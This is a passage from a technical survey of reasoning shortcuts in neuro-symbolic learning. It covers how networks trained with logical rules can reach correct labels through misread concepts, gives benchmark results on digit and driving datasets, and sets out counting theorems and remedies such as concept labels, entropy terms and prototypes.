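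The example also shows that the boundary between misreading symbols and vacuous satisfaction depends on how we write the rule. If we split the everyday rule into "if there is a pedestrian, stop" and "if there is a red light, stop", the network satisfies the first vacuously, because it never reports a pedestrian, and the second accounts for every stop. But a remedy that strengthens the "then" part, like the dual variables of Li and colleagues, would be useless here because the car already stops whenever it should.

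### Measured gaps on digits

Several research groups have compared how well networks predict labels with how well they predict concepts. They mostly report the F1 score, which combines the share of the network's positive answers that are correct with the share of true cases it finds. A perfect score is 100.

In the MNIST-EvenOdd test, networks learn to add two digits from only 16 of the 100 ordered pairs, each made up of two even digits or two odd digits. The sums of even digits are 0 + 6, 2 + 8, 4 + 6 and 4 + 8, and a network gets all of them right if it reads 0, 2, 4, 6 and 8 as 5, 7, 9, 1 and 3. Processing each image separately, as the networks of Marconato, Vergari and colleagues did, does not prevent this misreading.

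Bortolotti, Marconato and colleagues (2024), in *A Neuro-Symbolic Benchmark Suite for Concept Quality and Reasoning Shortcuts*, included the task in rsbench, a collection of tests for reasoning shortcuts. Andolfi and Giunchiglia (2025), in *Right for the Right Reasons*, later used the task to test CCN+, a newer system whose outputs always follow the rules. They took their other baselines' scores from rsbench, so the table lists only CCN+ from their work.

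| Study | System | F1 on labels | F1 on concepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marconato and colleagues | DeepProbLog | 85.1 | 0.1 |
| | Semantic loss | 99.3 | 0.2 |
| | Logic Tensor Networks | 98.1 | 0.3 |
| Bortolotti and colleagues | DeepProbLog | 94 | 6 |
| | Logic Tensor Networks | 66 | 5 |
| Andolfi and Giunchiglia | CCN+ | 92 | 1 |

A network that guessed digits at random would score roughly 10 on concepts. Scores close to zero therefore mean the network can tell many of the digits apart but consistently gives them the wrong names. It also gives several digits the same name. CCN+ used on average fewer than three of the ten digits. The training sums are all 6, 10 or 12, and the digits 3, 5 and 7 are enough to produce them. For example, reading 0 and 6 as 3, 2 and 8 as 5, and 4 as 7 gives the correct result for all four even sums.

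These gaps are about as large as they could be, but the researchers chose the training pairs so that shortcuts would exist. The experiments show that networks take shortcuts when these are available, but they are little evidence of how often that happens in ordinary applications.

A low concept score is not always evidence of a shortcut, either. In Kand-Logic, another rsbench task, the network has to decide whether pictures of coloured shapes share a pattern. Bortolotti and colleagues' DeepProbLog networks scored 87 on labels and 25 on concepts, which fits the definition of a shortcut reasonably well. In Andolfi and Giunchiglia's version, DeepProbLog also scored about 25 on concepts, but it had failed to learn the task, getting only 50% of the yes-or-no labels right.

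### Measured gaps on driving scenes

BDD-OIA is more informative about real applications because nobody designed it to contain shortcuts. Its full version has four actions and 21 concepts. Marconato, Vergari and colleagues trained DeepProbLog on it with and without concept labels, and averaged the results over ten runs. They also trained a concept extractor on the concept labels alone, then kept it fixed while DeepProbLog derived the actions.

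| Training | F1 on actions | F1 on concepts |
|---|---|---|
| Action labels only | 71.4 | 39.4 |
| Action and concept labels | 68.2 | 60.5 |
| Concept labels only | 64.8 | 60.3 |

Even with concept labels, the concept score is only about 60, so the 39.4 scored without them should be compared with 60 rather than 100. The missing labels account for that gap of about 21 points. The network with the worst concept score also predicted actions best, so an engineer choosing among the three by action accuracy would pick the wrong one.

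The concept labels are part of the difficulty. Andolfi and Giunchiglia point out that a BDD-OIA image is labeled as containing a pedestrian only if the pedestrian was the reason for stopping. If people are crossing while the light is red, the image is labeled for the light and not for the people, so a network that correctly reports the pedestrians loses points. By their count, 3,766 of the 16,080 training images are labeled for a red light and only 116 for a person as an obstacle. The average over 21 concepts is therefore a very poor measure of how often a network mistakes a pedestrian for a red light.

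Andolfi and Giunchiglia also trained DeepProbLog on BDD-OIA themselves, with a separate extractor for each concept. It scored about 60 on actions and 8 on concepts. This confirms the gap between action and concept scores, but the concept score is so far below the earlier 39.4 that the size of the gap must depend heavily on the set-up.

### What happens when the concepts are reused

Bortolotti and colleagues tested the ambulance scenario. Since BDD-OIA offers no way to create new situations, they built SDD-OIA, a version with computer-generated traffic scenes. They trained networks under the everyday rules and then tested them under the emergency rules. They compared these with an ordinary network without rules and another that used CLIP, a large pretrained image model.

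| System | F1 on actions, everyday rules | F1 on concepts | F1 on actions, emergency rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepProbLog | 80 | 49 | 62 |
| Logic Tensor Networks | 82 | 46 | 72 |
| Ordinary network | 93 | 44 | 47 |
| Network with CLIP | 90 | 43 | 81 |

Both rule-based systems got worse, as expected from the ambulance argument. A system with correct concepts should lose no points when the rules change, but the experiment didn't test this with a DeepProbLog network that had correct concepts. The network with CLIP lost only 9 points although its concepts were no better than the others', which is hard to explain. The score is an average over all the actions, so it doesn't show how often the ambulance would have driven at a pedestrian.

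The evidence is stronger for continual learning, in which a network learns tasks one after another. Marconato, Bontempo and colleagues (2023), in *Neuro-Symbolic Continual Learning*, created a series of five tasks. For each picture of two objects, the network had to predict whether they had the same colour, the same shape, both or neither. Each task introduced two new colours and two new shapes.

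A simplified version with only colours shows how the shortcut develops. In the first task, all objects are grey or red, and the network learns both colours correctly. In the second, they are green or blue, and the network can classify green as grey and blue as red. It would still answer every question in both tasks correctly, but it would classify a green object and a grey one as the same colour if they appeared together.

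The researchers trained DeepProbLog on the five tasks without concept labels, replaying stored examples from earlier tasks so that it would not forget them. On new combinations of familiar objects, its accuracy was about 25%, no better than guessing among the four possible answers. In a similar experiment with even digits first and odd digits second, its accuracy on new pairs was about 10%. Replaying old examples could not prevent these failures, because the wrong concepts also give the correct answers for those examples.

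Shortcuts also make explanations misleading. If the network mistakes a pedestrian for a red light and stops, an engineer who checks its concepts will find a red light given as the reason. Stopping was correct and a red light is a good reason to stop, so the engineer would have to look at the image to suspect a mistake. A formal proof that the car always stops for a "pedestrian" would also be misleading, because the network's "pedestrian" concept may not match actual pedestrians.

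### Does it matter if the labels are right?

Marconato and colleagues accept that reasoning shortcuts are harmless in some applications. By definition, a shortcut doesn't make the labels less accurate. In systems like DeepProbLog, the labels also still comply with the rules, because the inference layer derives a permitted label from whatever concepts it receives. An engineer who needs only accurate, compliant labels therefore has nothing to fix. On familiar roads, a car that stops for every pedestrian and every red light is equally safe whether or not it can tell pedestrians from red lights.

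This reply is correct as long as the rules and the kind of data stay the same and nobody relies on the concepts, but accepting it means giving up much of the reason for using concepts. An engineer who cares only about accurate actions could train an ordinary network. In the synthetic traffic scenes, an ordinary network scored 93 under the everyday rules, compared with 80 for DeepProbLog, although the ordinary network's results varied a lot between runs.

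In that case, the rules add compliance, and its value depends on which symbols a rule mentions. "If the car stops, it does not move forward" relates two actions whose meanings are fixed by the training labels, so when the network's outputs comply with this rule, the car does too, even on unfamiliar roads. "If there is a pedestrian, stop" mentions a concept that has no labels, so the inference layer can guarantee only that the car stops when the network predicts a pedestrian. The ambulance complied with its pedestrian rule in this sense.

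## When do rules and data force the intended meaning?

Correct labels force correct concepts if every combination of concepts has its own label. Suppose the car had to give its reason as well as its action, so that the possible labels were "go", "stop for a red light", "stop for a pedestrian" and "stop for both". A network that always predicted these labels correctly would also have to identify which images contain pedestrians. But these labels amount to concept labels, which training with rules was meant to make unnecessary. Most tasks have fewer labels than combinations of concepts. To measure how ambiguous such a task is, we have to count the misreadings that fit its rules and labels.

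### The map from true to learned concepts

Let g be the combination of concepts truly present in an image, such as "pedestrian, no red light", and c the combination that the concept extractor predicts. There are infinitely many possible extractors but only finitely many combinations of concepts, so it is easier to study how true combinations map to predicted ones. Marconato and colleagues define a map α that does this, where α(g) is the extractor's average prediction over all images whose true concepts are g. The map is deterministic if, for every g, the extractor predicts the same combination with probability 1 on all these images. It is then a table with one predicted combination for each true one. The intended map leaves every combination unchanged.

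With β as the inference layer again, labels cannot reveal a wrong map if

β(α(g)) = β(g) for every g that occurs in the training data.

Every map that meets this condition, other than the intended one, is a reasoning shortcut.

### Counting the maps

In 2023, Marconato and colleagues proved that the number of deterministic shortcuts is the number of learnable maps that meet this condition, minus one for the intended map.

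The smallest interesting case is XOR on two bits, where the label is 1 if exactly one bit is 1. These are three of the maps that preserve every label:

| True bits | Label | Intended map | Merging map | Flipping map |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 1, 1 |
| 0, 1 | 1 | 0, 1 | 0, 1 | 1, 0 |
| 1, 0 | 1 | 1, 0 | 0, 1 | 0, 1 |
| 1, 1 | 0 | 1, 1 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |

Two combinations have the label 0. A map that preserves the labels can send each of them to itself or to the other, which gives 2 × 2 = 4 possibilities. The two combinations with the label 1 also give 4. So 4 × 4 = 16 of the 256 possible maps preserve the labels. One of these is the intended map, and the other 15 are shortcuts.

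If the same network reads each bit separately, it can read a bit in only four ways: correctly, flipped, always as 0 or always as 1. The last two give every pair the label 0, so they fail on pairs whose bits differ. Flipping both bits doesn't change whether they differ, so the flipped reading is the only shortcut.

This case also exposes a slip in the survey by Marconato and colleagues, which treats a task as admitting shortcuts when the count is greater than 1. The survey's formula already subtracts the intended map, so the threshold should be 0. A threshold of 1 was correct in the original theorem because the count there included the intended map.

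When the network can learn any map and the training data contain every combination, the number of label-preserving maps is the product of nⁿ over all labels, where n is the number of combinations that lead to a given label.

| Task | Combinations per label | Label-preserving maps, any network | Same network reads each part separately |
|---|---|---|---|
| XOR on two bits | 2 and 2 | 16 | 2 |
| XOR on three bits | 4 and 4 | 65,536 | 1 |
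| Adding two digits | 1 to 10 | about 5 × 10⁷⁸ | 1 |
| Stop or go | 7 and 1 | 823,543 | does not apply |

The last row is the driving task, with the concepts green light, red light and pedestrian. The car may go only if there is a green light, no red light and no pedestrian. The other seven combinations mean "stop", so there are 7⁷ × 1¹ − 1 = 823,542 shortcuts. Most of them are bizarre, but they include the one that reports a red light for every pedestrian.

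When the same network reads each of the three bits separately, there is no shortcut, because flipping all three changes the label. Using a different network for each position allows three shortcuts, since any two networks can flip their bits while the third reads correctly. In digit addition, a pair of identical digits *c* has the sum 2*c*, which fixes the reading of *c*. The table thus explains why, in the earlier experiments, nearly all networks that saw both digits together learned a shortcut and none that read them separately did.

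Separate reading would help in the driving task too, because if each output could depend only on its own true concept, only the intended map would remain. But nobody can divide a street scene into a part that shows the pedestrian and a part that shows the light before a network has learned to find them.

Missing data increase the number of shortcuts, because a map can assign anything to a combination that never occurs in training. If the images never showed a pedestrian together with a red light, two combinations would be missing, one with a green light and one without. Two of the seven factors of 7 would become 8, raising the number of shortcuts to 1,075,647. Additional data can remove shortcuts altogether. In the example with only two sums, 2 + 3 = 5 and 4 + 5 = 9, sixty readings fit the data. Adding pairs of fives with the label 10 fixes the 5 and therefore the 4. Adding pairs of a 3 and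 a 5 with the label 8 then fixes the 3 and therefore the 2, which leaves only the correct reading.

DeepProbLog, the semantic loss and Logic Tensor Networks have the same deterministic shortcuts, because they derive the same labels from concepts that are certain and differ only in how they treat uncertain ones.

### What zero shortcuts guarantee

A network that assigns probabilities to concepts can mix several maps. For every image that requires a stop, it might assign probability 1 to a pedestrian and 0.5 to a red light. The rules then imply "stop" with certainty, but no single map describes the network. Two label-preserving maps have infinitely many mixtures, though a system that predicts its concepts independently cannot express all of them.

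Bortolotti, Marconato and colleagues (2025) proved in *Shortcuts and Identifiability in Concept-based Models from a Neuro-Symbolic Lens* that, under certain assumptions, if a task has no deterministic shortcuts, every network that fits the labels as well as possible has the correct concepts. Statisticians call this property identifiability. Under those assumptions, checking for deterministic shortcuts is enough, and the mixtures don't need to be examined.

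DeepProbLog computes the probability of a label by adding up the probabilities of all combinations that lead to it. If the correct label always gets probability 1, combinations that lead to a wrong label have probability 0. So any map that sends each true combination to one the model predicts with nonzero probability never gives a wrong label. If the intended map is the only one that never gives a wrong label, then the model can assign nonzero probability only to the correct combination.

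The theorem needs four assumptions.

1. The true concepts and the rules fully explain the labels. This fails if drivers in the training data also stopped for something that is not among the concepts, such as an ambulance behind them.
2. The image settles which concepts are present. A pedestrian hidden behind a van violates this.
3. The rules assign exactly one label to each combination.
4. The inference layer satisfies extremality, which means that it cannot be as certain of a label when it receives a mixture of concepts as when it receives definite ones.

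Without the third assumption, a shortcut can exist even when the count of deterministic shortcuts is zero. Suppose the only concept is the colour of the light, and drivers stop at half of all yellow lights. A network could report each yellow light as red or green with probability 0.5 each. It would then predict "stop" half the time, which matches the data perfectly. But always reporting yellow as red, or always as green, would fit the data badly, so the count is zero.

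Extremality is a condition on any two combinations c and c′ that lead to different labels. If they have probabilities λ and 1 − λ, with λ strictly between 0 and 1, the highest label probability must be lower than the larger of the highest label probabilities under c alone and c′ alone. In digit addition, for example, a network may split its probability between "0 and 1", whose sum is 1, and "0 and 2", whose sum is 2. DeepProbLog then gives these sums the probabilities λ and 1 − λ. Neither reaches 1, so the loss penalizes the split.

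Marconato and colleagues state that extremality holds for DeepProbLog and the semantic loss, and also for Logic Tensor Networks if their operators come from t-norms. The Łukasiewicz operators are a reason for caution because they make one version of "exactly one of a and b" fully true when both outputs are 0.5. An even mixture of "neither" and "both" produces these outputs, although each of those combinations breaks the rule. Extremality as defined compares only combinations with different labels, so it does not exclude this case.

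The theorem's main condition is also harder to meet than it looks. If a network can learn any map, the product of the factors nⁿ equals 1 only when every label belongs to a single combination, which is equivalent to having concept labels. The theorem therefore adds something beyond that case only if the network's design limits which maps it can learn.

Bortolotti and colleagues prove their result for a more general setting, in which the network also has to learn the inference layer. Since nobody has named the concepts in advance, they allow the network to reorder or rename them, provided that the learned rules compensate. This setting has its own shortcuts. Suppose the task is to decide whether the sum of two digits is odd, and the training data contains only even-even, odd-odd and odd-even pairs. A network can learn to represent odd digits as 1 and even digits as 0, then subtract the second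 number from the first. This gives the right answer on all the training data but fails on even-odd pairs.

### How large can the concept error be?

The survey by Marconato and colleagues also describes knowledge complexity, a measure from *Analysis for Abductive Learning and Neural-Symbolic Reasoning Shortcuts* (Yang, Wei and colleagues, 2024). It is the number of concept combinations that a label rules out, averaged over the labels in the data. In the driving task with three concepts, "go" rules out seven combinations and "stop" rules out one. If half of the images are labeled "go" and half "stop", the knowledge complexity is (7 + 1)/2 = 4.

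The highest possible value is the number of combinations minus one, here 7. Yang, Wei and colleagues proved that below this maximum, a sufficiently flexible network can have zero label loss and arbitrarily large concept loss. In that case, some label must be compatible with at least two combinations. For an image with that label, the network can put nearly all its probability on the wrong combination and the rest on the true one. Both fit the label, so the label loss is zero. The concept loss is minus the logarithm of the true combination's probability, so it grows without limit as that probability approaches zero.

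The loss that can be unbounded is the logarithmic loss. A network that is wrong about the concepts in only 1% of images can have an unbounded loss if it assigns the correct concepts a probability close enough to zero. The theorem therefore can't be used to predict how many images a network will get wrong.

Reaching the maximum does not always ensure that a network learns to recognize the concepts either. In the driving task, the average can be 7 only if every training image has the label "go". A network trained on these images would predict the correct concepts for all of them, because each shows a green light, no red light and no pedestrian. But it could also predict this combination for every other image, including those that show a red light or a pedestrian.

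Better guarantees are possible for networks that read each part of the input separately. The survey reports a condition from *On Learning Latent Models with Multi-Instance Weak Supervision* (Wang, Tsamoura and Roth, 2023). It applies to inputs whose k parts all show the same thing, such as two images of a 3. Two such inputs must have different labels if they show different things. Adding two digits meets this condition, because the sums 0, 2, 4 and so on up to 18 all differ. XOR on two bits does not, because 0, 0 and 1, 1 both have the label 0.

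If the condition holds, the concept error is at most on the order of the k-th root of the label error. For two digits, a label error of 1% would limit the concept error to about 10%, up to a constant factor. The number of training examples the guarantee requires grows slightly faster than 1/εᵏ, where ε is the acceptable concept error, so halving ε for two digits requires more than four times as many examples. Unlike the counting theorem, this result covers finite data and networks that make some label errors.

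### Giving names to groups of images

He and Li (2025), in *A Learnability Analysis on Neuro-Symbolic Learning*, make the stronger assumption that the network already sorts images correctly into groups, with all the threes and nothing else in one group, but hasn't learned which name belongs to which group. Learning the concepts then means assigning L names to L groups. Each training example constrains this assignment, so learning becomes a constraint satisfaction problem, like a sudoku.

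In digit addition, a pair with the sum 0 shows that the group of both images is "0". A pair made up of one of these zeros and an unknown digit, with the sum 1, then identifies "1", and the rest follow in the same way. He and Li call a task learnable if the concept error can be made as small as desired by collecting enough examples and minimising the label error. They show that a task is learnable if its constraint problem has exactly one solution, and unlearnable otherwise. For learnable tasks, the expected concept error is below ε once the number of examples exceeds

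(1/κ) × log(B/ε),

where B depends on the task and κ on how the data are distributed. Halving ε adds a fixed number of examples, log 2/κ, which is a far milder requirement than the one for networks that have to learn the groups as well.

If there are several solutions, let d be the number of groups on which they do not all agree. With unlimited data, the expected concept error is at most d/L. In MNIST-EvenOdd, the constraints allow two assignments, the correct one and one that swaps the even and odd digits. They disagree on all ten digits, so the bound is 10/10, or 100%, which rules out no error rate. The networks in the earlier experiments came close to 100% error.

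He and Li prove that without their assumption about groups, a sufficiently flexible network can minimise the label error with the wrong concepts whenever some label has more than one possible explanation. They hope that pretraining will produce suitable groups, since pretrained networks tend to place similar images close together. But training on labels may work against this, since Andolfi and Giunchiglia's network merged most of the digits in MNIST-EvenOdd.

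### Swaps, rotations and a search for other solutions

Takemura, Inoue and Nishino also treat the naming of concepts as a constraint problem in *Constraint-Based Analysis of Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Learning*. They ask whether one can recognise a safe set of rules without solving the whole problem. An obvious test is to swap two names, such as "2" and "3", and check whether all the rules still hold. They call a set of rules discriminative if no such swap turns one valid assignment into another.

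If the intended assignment is the only valid one, the rules must be discriminative, because a successful swap would produce a second valid assignment. The reverse does not hold. Their counterexample has three outputs, which should mean 0, 1 and 2, and two rules: the second output is one more than the first, and the third is one more than the second. The arithmetic is modulo 3, so 0 follows 2. Three assignments satisfy both rules:

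- 0, 1, 2 (the intended one)
- 1, 2, 0
- 2, 0, 1

Swapping any two names breaks a rule. For example, swapping 0 and 1 in the intended assignment gives 1, 0, 2, and 0 is not one more than 1. But moving all three names one step along the circle, in either direction, breaks no rule, so the rules pass the test and still allow two shortcuts. With the two sums, the cause was that one group of outputs was independent of another. That cannot be the cause here, because the rules connect all three outputs.

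Since no simple test is known to suffice, they use a solver for answer set programming to search for shortcuts directly:

1. The engineer supplies the outputs, the names, the rules and the intended assignment.
2. The program checks that the intended assignment obeys all the rules, and reports an error if it does not.
3. The program excludes the intended assignment and searches for any other that obeys them.
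4. If the search finds none, the task has no shortcuts. Otherwise, each assignment it finds is one.

Takemura, Inoue and Nishino prove that deciding whether a task is free of shortcuts is coNP-complete. A shortcut is easy to verify once found, but no known method can quickly confirm, for every set of rules, that none exists. On eight benchmark tasks, however, each search took about half a second or less. They searched each task once over all assignments and once over one-to-one assignments, in which no two outputs share a name, and stopped counting at 10,000.

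| Task | Outputs | Shortcuts, all assignments | Shortcuts, one-to-one only |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST-XOR | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| MNIST-Half | 5 | 2 | 0 |
| MNIST-EvenOdd | 10 | 35 | 1 |
| MNIST-Math | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| Kandinsky | 8 | 10,000 or more | 3,455 |
| CLE4EVR | 8 | 10,000 or more | 5,759 |
| BDD-OIA | 21 | 10,000 or more | 10,000 or more |
| SDD-OIA | 21 | 10,000 or more | 10,000 or more |

MNIST-Half shows why the difference between the columns matters. Its digits run from 0 to 4, and its training sums are 0 + 0, 0 + 1, 2 + 3 and 2 + 4. Only a single one-to-one assignment fits these sums, so the task is learnable under He and Li's theory. But a network that can merge digits could read 2, 3 and 4 as 3, 2 and 3, or as 4, 1 and 2. An engineer who searches only among one-to-one assignments would wrongly conclude that the task is safe.

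For the tasks in the last four rows, the constraints came from between two and eight made-up examples, not from the training data. Real data would impose more constraints and might exclude many of the assignments, so we can't tell from the table how many shortcuts the driving datasets admit.

We can check the number for MNIST-EvenOdd by hand. If a network reads a 6 as *t*, the four even sums force it to read 0 as 6 − *t*, 4 as 10 − *t*, 8 as *t* + 2 and 2 as 8 − *t*. All five values lie between 0 and 9 only if *t* is between 1 and 6. The odd digits also allow six readings, so there are 6 × 6 = 36 combinations. One is the intended reading and the other 35 are shortcuts. Marconato and colleagues counted 7 × 7 = 49 combinations, which seems to be an error.

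### Why the count does not predict what a network learns

Experiments do not support using the number of shortcuts as a measure of risk. Digit addition has about 5 × 10⁷⁸ label-preserving maps when a network sees both digits together. If training chose among them at random, it would almost certainly miss the intended one. Yet Marconato and colleagues found that about one in six of their networks trained with the semantic loss had avoided a shortcut. The count includes maps that assign a 3 one value beside a 4 and a different value beside a 5. Gradient descent probably rarely learns these, since similar images usually produce similar outputs.

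MNIST-EvenOdd is the opposite case. Only 36 readings fit, and in each half of the digits the network gets either all five right or all five wrong. Choosing among these readings at random would therefore give correct readings for about a sixth of the digits on average. The concept scores in the experiments were far lower, so training seems to have favoured the wrong readings. This may be because the intended readings lie at the ends of the range (*t* = 6 for the even digits, and for the odd digits a 1 read as 1), whereas a network that starts out uncertain may settle near the middle. With *t* = 3, the even digits need only three names, which fits the merging that Andolfi and Giunchiglia observed. No theorem in this literature describes such preferences, but Bortolotti and colleagues noticed a related one in networks that learn their own rules, which tended to learn rules much simpler than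 the correct ones.

The theorems about counts and identifiability also assume unlimited data and a network that has reached the lowest possible loss. Real networks often finish training well above that loss. DeepProbLog scored 71.4 on the actions in BDD-OIA, so its poor concepts may be partly due to ordinary errors that more data or longer training could correct. Even a task without shortcuts guarantees good concepts only if gradient descent finds the best solution. The results on finite data avoid some of these assumptions, but they require a network that processes each part separately or has already sorted the images into groups. Marconato and colleagues regard a theory that combines the two approaches as an open problem.

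## How can misread symbols be prevented or detected?

A network can misread its symbols when several readings fit the labels and it learns a wrong one. Most remedies reduce how many readings fit, by adding information or restricting the network. Others only influence which of these readings the network learns. If a wrong reading remains possible, an engineer can still try to find out which concepts the network has misread.

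### Labels for some of the concepts

The most direct remedy is to label the concepts in some training images and add a cross-entropy term for those labels to the loss. This requires the annotation that engineers had hoped to avoid by training with rules.

The number of labels needed to rule out misread symbols depends on the rules. *Constraint-Based Analysis of Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Learning* gives an example with four outputs that should mean 0, 1, 2 and 3. Each number may occur only once, the first and last outputs must add up to 3, and so must the two in the middle. Eight assignments satisfy these rules. Labeling the first output as 0 leaves two, and labeling the second output leaves only the correct one. In general, identifying one of M assignments with r possible values per output takes at least log M / log r labels. Here that is 1.5, so at least two labels are needed.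 In the worst case, every output on which the assignments disagree needs a label.

The paper also tests a repair program that searches for a shortcut, reveals the meaning of one output that the shortcut gets wrong, and repeats until it finds no more shortcuts. On MNIST-EvenOdd, revealing two meanings removed all 35 shortcuts, as one would expect, since one even and one odd digit determine all the others. On BDD-OIA, the program had to reveal the meaning of all 21 outputs, so the rules did not reduce the number of labels needed, although the program had only a few made-up scenes. On SDD-OIA, it did not finish within 100 rounds, which Takemura, Inoue and Nishino attribute to the difficulty of the problem. But each round settles a new output, so 21 rounds should always be enough for 21 outputs. A mistake in the program or in the encoded rules seems more likely.

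These counts assume that a network that learns a concept from a few labelled images recognises it everywhere. A flexible network may instead fit the labelled combinations of concepts and misread the others. Marconato and colleagues note in their 2026 survey that excluding every shortcut may then require labels for every combination. The labels must also be correct. Concept labels raised DeepProbLog's concept score on BDD-OIA by about 21 points but did not help with left turns, because annotators had marked the relevant concepts as absent in many images.

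### More tasks and more specific rules

Another way to add information is to train the network on several tasks that share the same concepts. A reading then has to give correct labels on all of them. In the example with only two sums, 2 + 3 = 5 and 4 + 5 = 9, sixty readings fit the data. Suppose the network must also predict the product of each pair. Two numbers with sum s and product p are the solutions of

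t² − st + p = 0,

so the network can read the second pair only as a 4 and a 5. Marconato and colleagues write that only the intended reading remains. However, addition and multiplication both ignore order, so the network can still swap the digits within each pair, which leaves four readings. A third task, to say whether the first digit is larger, would settle the order. Combined with the sum alone, this third task would leave 15 readings.

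In their 2023 experiments, Marconato and colleagues trained networks on three pairs of digits. When the only labels were sums, the concept score was 0.0 for DeepProbLog, the semantic loss and Logic Tensor Networks. With only products, it ranged from 37.6 to 78.1. With both, it was at least 98.3 for all three, which is probably the clearest success of any remedy.

Adding a second task requires a second set of labels, and it may be hard to find a task that separates the right concepts. The emergency rule would work in the driving example, but its labels would amount to pedestrian labels, because in an emergency the car must stop only for pedestrians. The everyday rule, which makes the car stop for a pedestrian or a red light, allows 26 shortcuts. Adding emergency labels for the same scenes leaves three, which concern only whether there is a red light next to a pedestrian.

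Engineers can also make the rules more specific, which requires no labels. Marconato and colleagues suggest adding a rule that a light cannot be red and green at once. If a pedestrian crosses while the light is green, a network that classifies the pedestrian as a red light would have to output both colours, which the new rule forbids.

This works only if the network recognises the green light. In the version of the task with 823,542 shortcuts, where the car goes only on a green light with nothing in the way, the new rule excludes two of the eight combinations of concepts. Five of the remaining six still mean "stop", which leaves 5⁵ − 1 = 3,124 shortcuts. With one of these, the network reports only a red light for every image that requires a stop. It never reports both colours, so it obeys the new rule without distinguishing pedestrians from red lights. The survey lists no experiment with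 this remedy, and it is impossible for some tasks, such as addition, whose rules can't be made more specific without changing what addition means.

### Restricting the network and adding terms to the loss

Processing each object separately eliminated the shortcuts on full digit addition, but not on MNIST-EvenOdd, where some digit pairs are missing. To do this in street scenes, the engineer first needs boxes around the objects. A pretrained detector can supply them, but its mistakes then enter the training data.

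A reconstruction term discourages a network from giving several concepts the same label. A second network, the decoder, must reproduce the image from the predicted concepts and additional numbers that describe style, such as the slant of the handwriting. If the first network labels both a 2 and a 4 as "3", the predicted concept does not determine which digit the decoder should draw. In theory, the term excludes all readings that merge concepts, provided that the style numbers contain no information about the digit. The method needs a larger network and is impractical for street scenes, where a pedestrian may occupy a small part of a complicated picture.

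An entropy term also discourages a network from merging concepts, and it needs no labels or decoder. Entropy measures how evenly the network distributes its predictions. The term averages the predictions over a batch of images and is zero when every name occurs equally often. However, nobody has proved that it reduces the number of shortcuts, and it relies on the concepts being about equally common. For pedestrians, it would push the network towards reporting one in half of all images.

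Marconato and colleagues tested these terms on MNIST-EvenOdd, alone and combined with concept labels. The table gives the F1 score on concepts, averaged over ten runs.

| Added to training | DeepProbLog | Semantic loss | Logic Tensor Networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| Reconstruction | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.0 |
| Entropy | 0.1 | 0.1 | 53.9 |
| Concept labels | 0.1 | 21.5 | 0.2 |
| Reconstruction and labels | 1.9 | 61.5 | 0.2 |
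| Entropy and labels | 88.0 | 41.5 | 98.6 |
| All three | 96.2 | 47.2 | 98.5 |

Only two of the task's 36 readings give every digit its own name. One is the intended reading, and the other swaps even and odd digits, so it misreads all ten. A term that only prevents digits from sharing a name can therefore leave the concept score at zero. A few labels can then rule out the swap, which would explain why entropy and labels work so well together.

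Labels alone should also have helped more than they did. A DeepProbLog network that had learned even one labelled digit would have scored well above 0.1, so the labels seem to have had almost no effect. The researchers chose the training settings that predicted the sums best, which may have kept the weight of the concept labels too low. Reconstruction with labels also did worse than the theory predicts, perhaps because the style numbers did carry information about the digit. These results contradict the survey's summary table, which lists reconstruction as preventing all shortcuts on addition tasks.

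On BDD-OIA, the entropy term raised DeepProbLog's concept score from 39.4 to 48.1 without concept labels, and the action score rose from 71.4 to 72.1. For some actions, however, the network still predicted the same combination of concepts for every image.

Contrastive learning has a similar purpose. The training program makes slightly altered copies of each image and rewards the network for predicting the same concepts for all copies and different concepts for other images. This is easier to optimise than reconstruction, but it isn't guaranteed to prevent shortcuts, and the survey lists no test of whether it does. The alterations must not change the meaning, as rotating a 6 by 180 degrees would by turning it into a 9. Also, in a batch of 32 digits, typically about three of the other images show the same digit as a given image, and the network is then rewarded for predicting different concepts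 for them.

### Prototypes and pretrained models

Prototypes get more use out of a few labels. The network turns each image into an array of numbers, its embedding. For each concept, the engineer labels a few examples, and the average of their embeddings becomes the prototype. The network assigns a new image to concepts according to its distance from each prototype, so it classifies an image of a 2 as "2" because the image resembles the labelled twos.

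Andolfi and Giunchiglia, who applied this method to reasoning shortcuts, proved that one labelled example per concept can reduce the number of shortcuts as much as labelling everything would. The proof assumes that the images of each concept form a separate cluster. This is plausible for digits but less so for a concept like "obstacle", which covers very different objects. According to Marconato and colleagues, prototypes prevented all shortcuts on digit addition and on two datasets of coloured shapes, but not on BDD-OIA.

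A pretrained model could supply the labels instead of a person. Vision-language models, which process images and text together, can answer questions like "Is there a pedestrian in this picture?" They learned from huge numbers of captioned images, and a model that confused pedestrians with red lights would match many of those captions badly. However, the survey cites 2025 work by Debole and colleagues and by Wüst and colleagues that found such models can miss even basic visual concepts. Models have improved since, so error rates are probably lower now. As of July 2026, Marconato and colleagues still treated the connection between pretrained models and reasoning shortcuts as a question for future research.

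Labels from a model don't have to be very accurate if only a few readings remain. For example, 100 labels that are each correct with a probability of 60% would almost always be enough to choose between the intended reading of MNIST-EvenOdd and the swap, as long as the errors are independent. Systematic errors are more dangerous. If a model never detects pedestrians at night, more of its labels will only teach the network the same mistake.

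In *Synthesizing Visual Concepts as Vision-Language Programs* (2025), a pretrained vision-language model does all the perception and a program does the reasoning. The combination solved visual reasoning tasks better than the models did alone, but correct answers don't show that the concepts were correct. Stein and colleagues (2025), whose work the survey describes, found that language models asked to write both the concepts and the program sometimes produce badly grounded symbols that still lead to accurate answers.

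### MNIST-Half: ambiguity or failed training?

If ambiguity causes the misreading, removing the ambiguity should prevent it. Takemura and Inoue tested this with MNIST-Half, which gives the network only the digits 0 to 4 and four sums: 0 + 0 = 0, 0 + 1 = 1, 2 + 3 = 5 and 2 + 4 = 6.

The first two sums fix the readings of 0 and 1. The other two still allow the network to read 2, 3 and 4 in the three ways already mentioned: correctly; as 3, 2 and 3; or as 4, 1 and 2.

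Takemura and Inoue then added further sums. Case 1 has the original four, and Case 2 adds 0 + 2 = 2. Case 3 adds 0 + 3 = 3 to Case 2, Case 4 adds 0 + 4 = 4 to Case 2 instead, and Case 5 contains all seven sums. They used the same training settings as for MNIST-6 and again averaged the results over ten runs. The table gives the percentage of digits the network read correctly. NeurASP has two rows, one for a program that defines addition as a list of permitted pairs and one for a program that uses an arithmetic formula.

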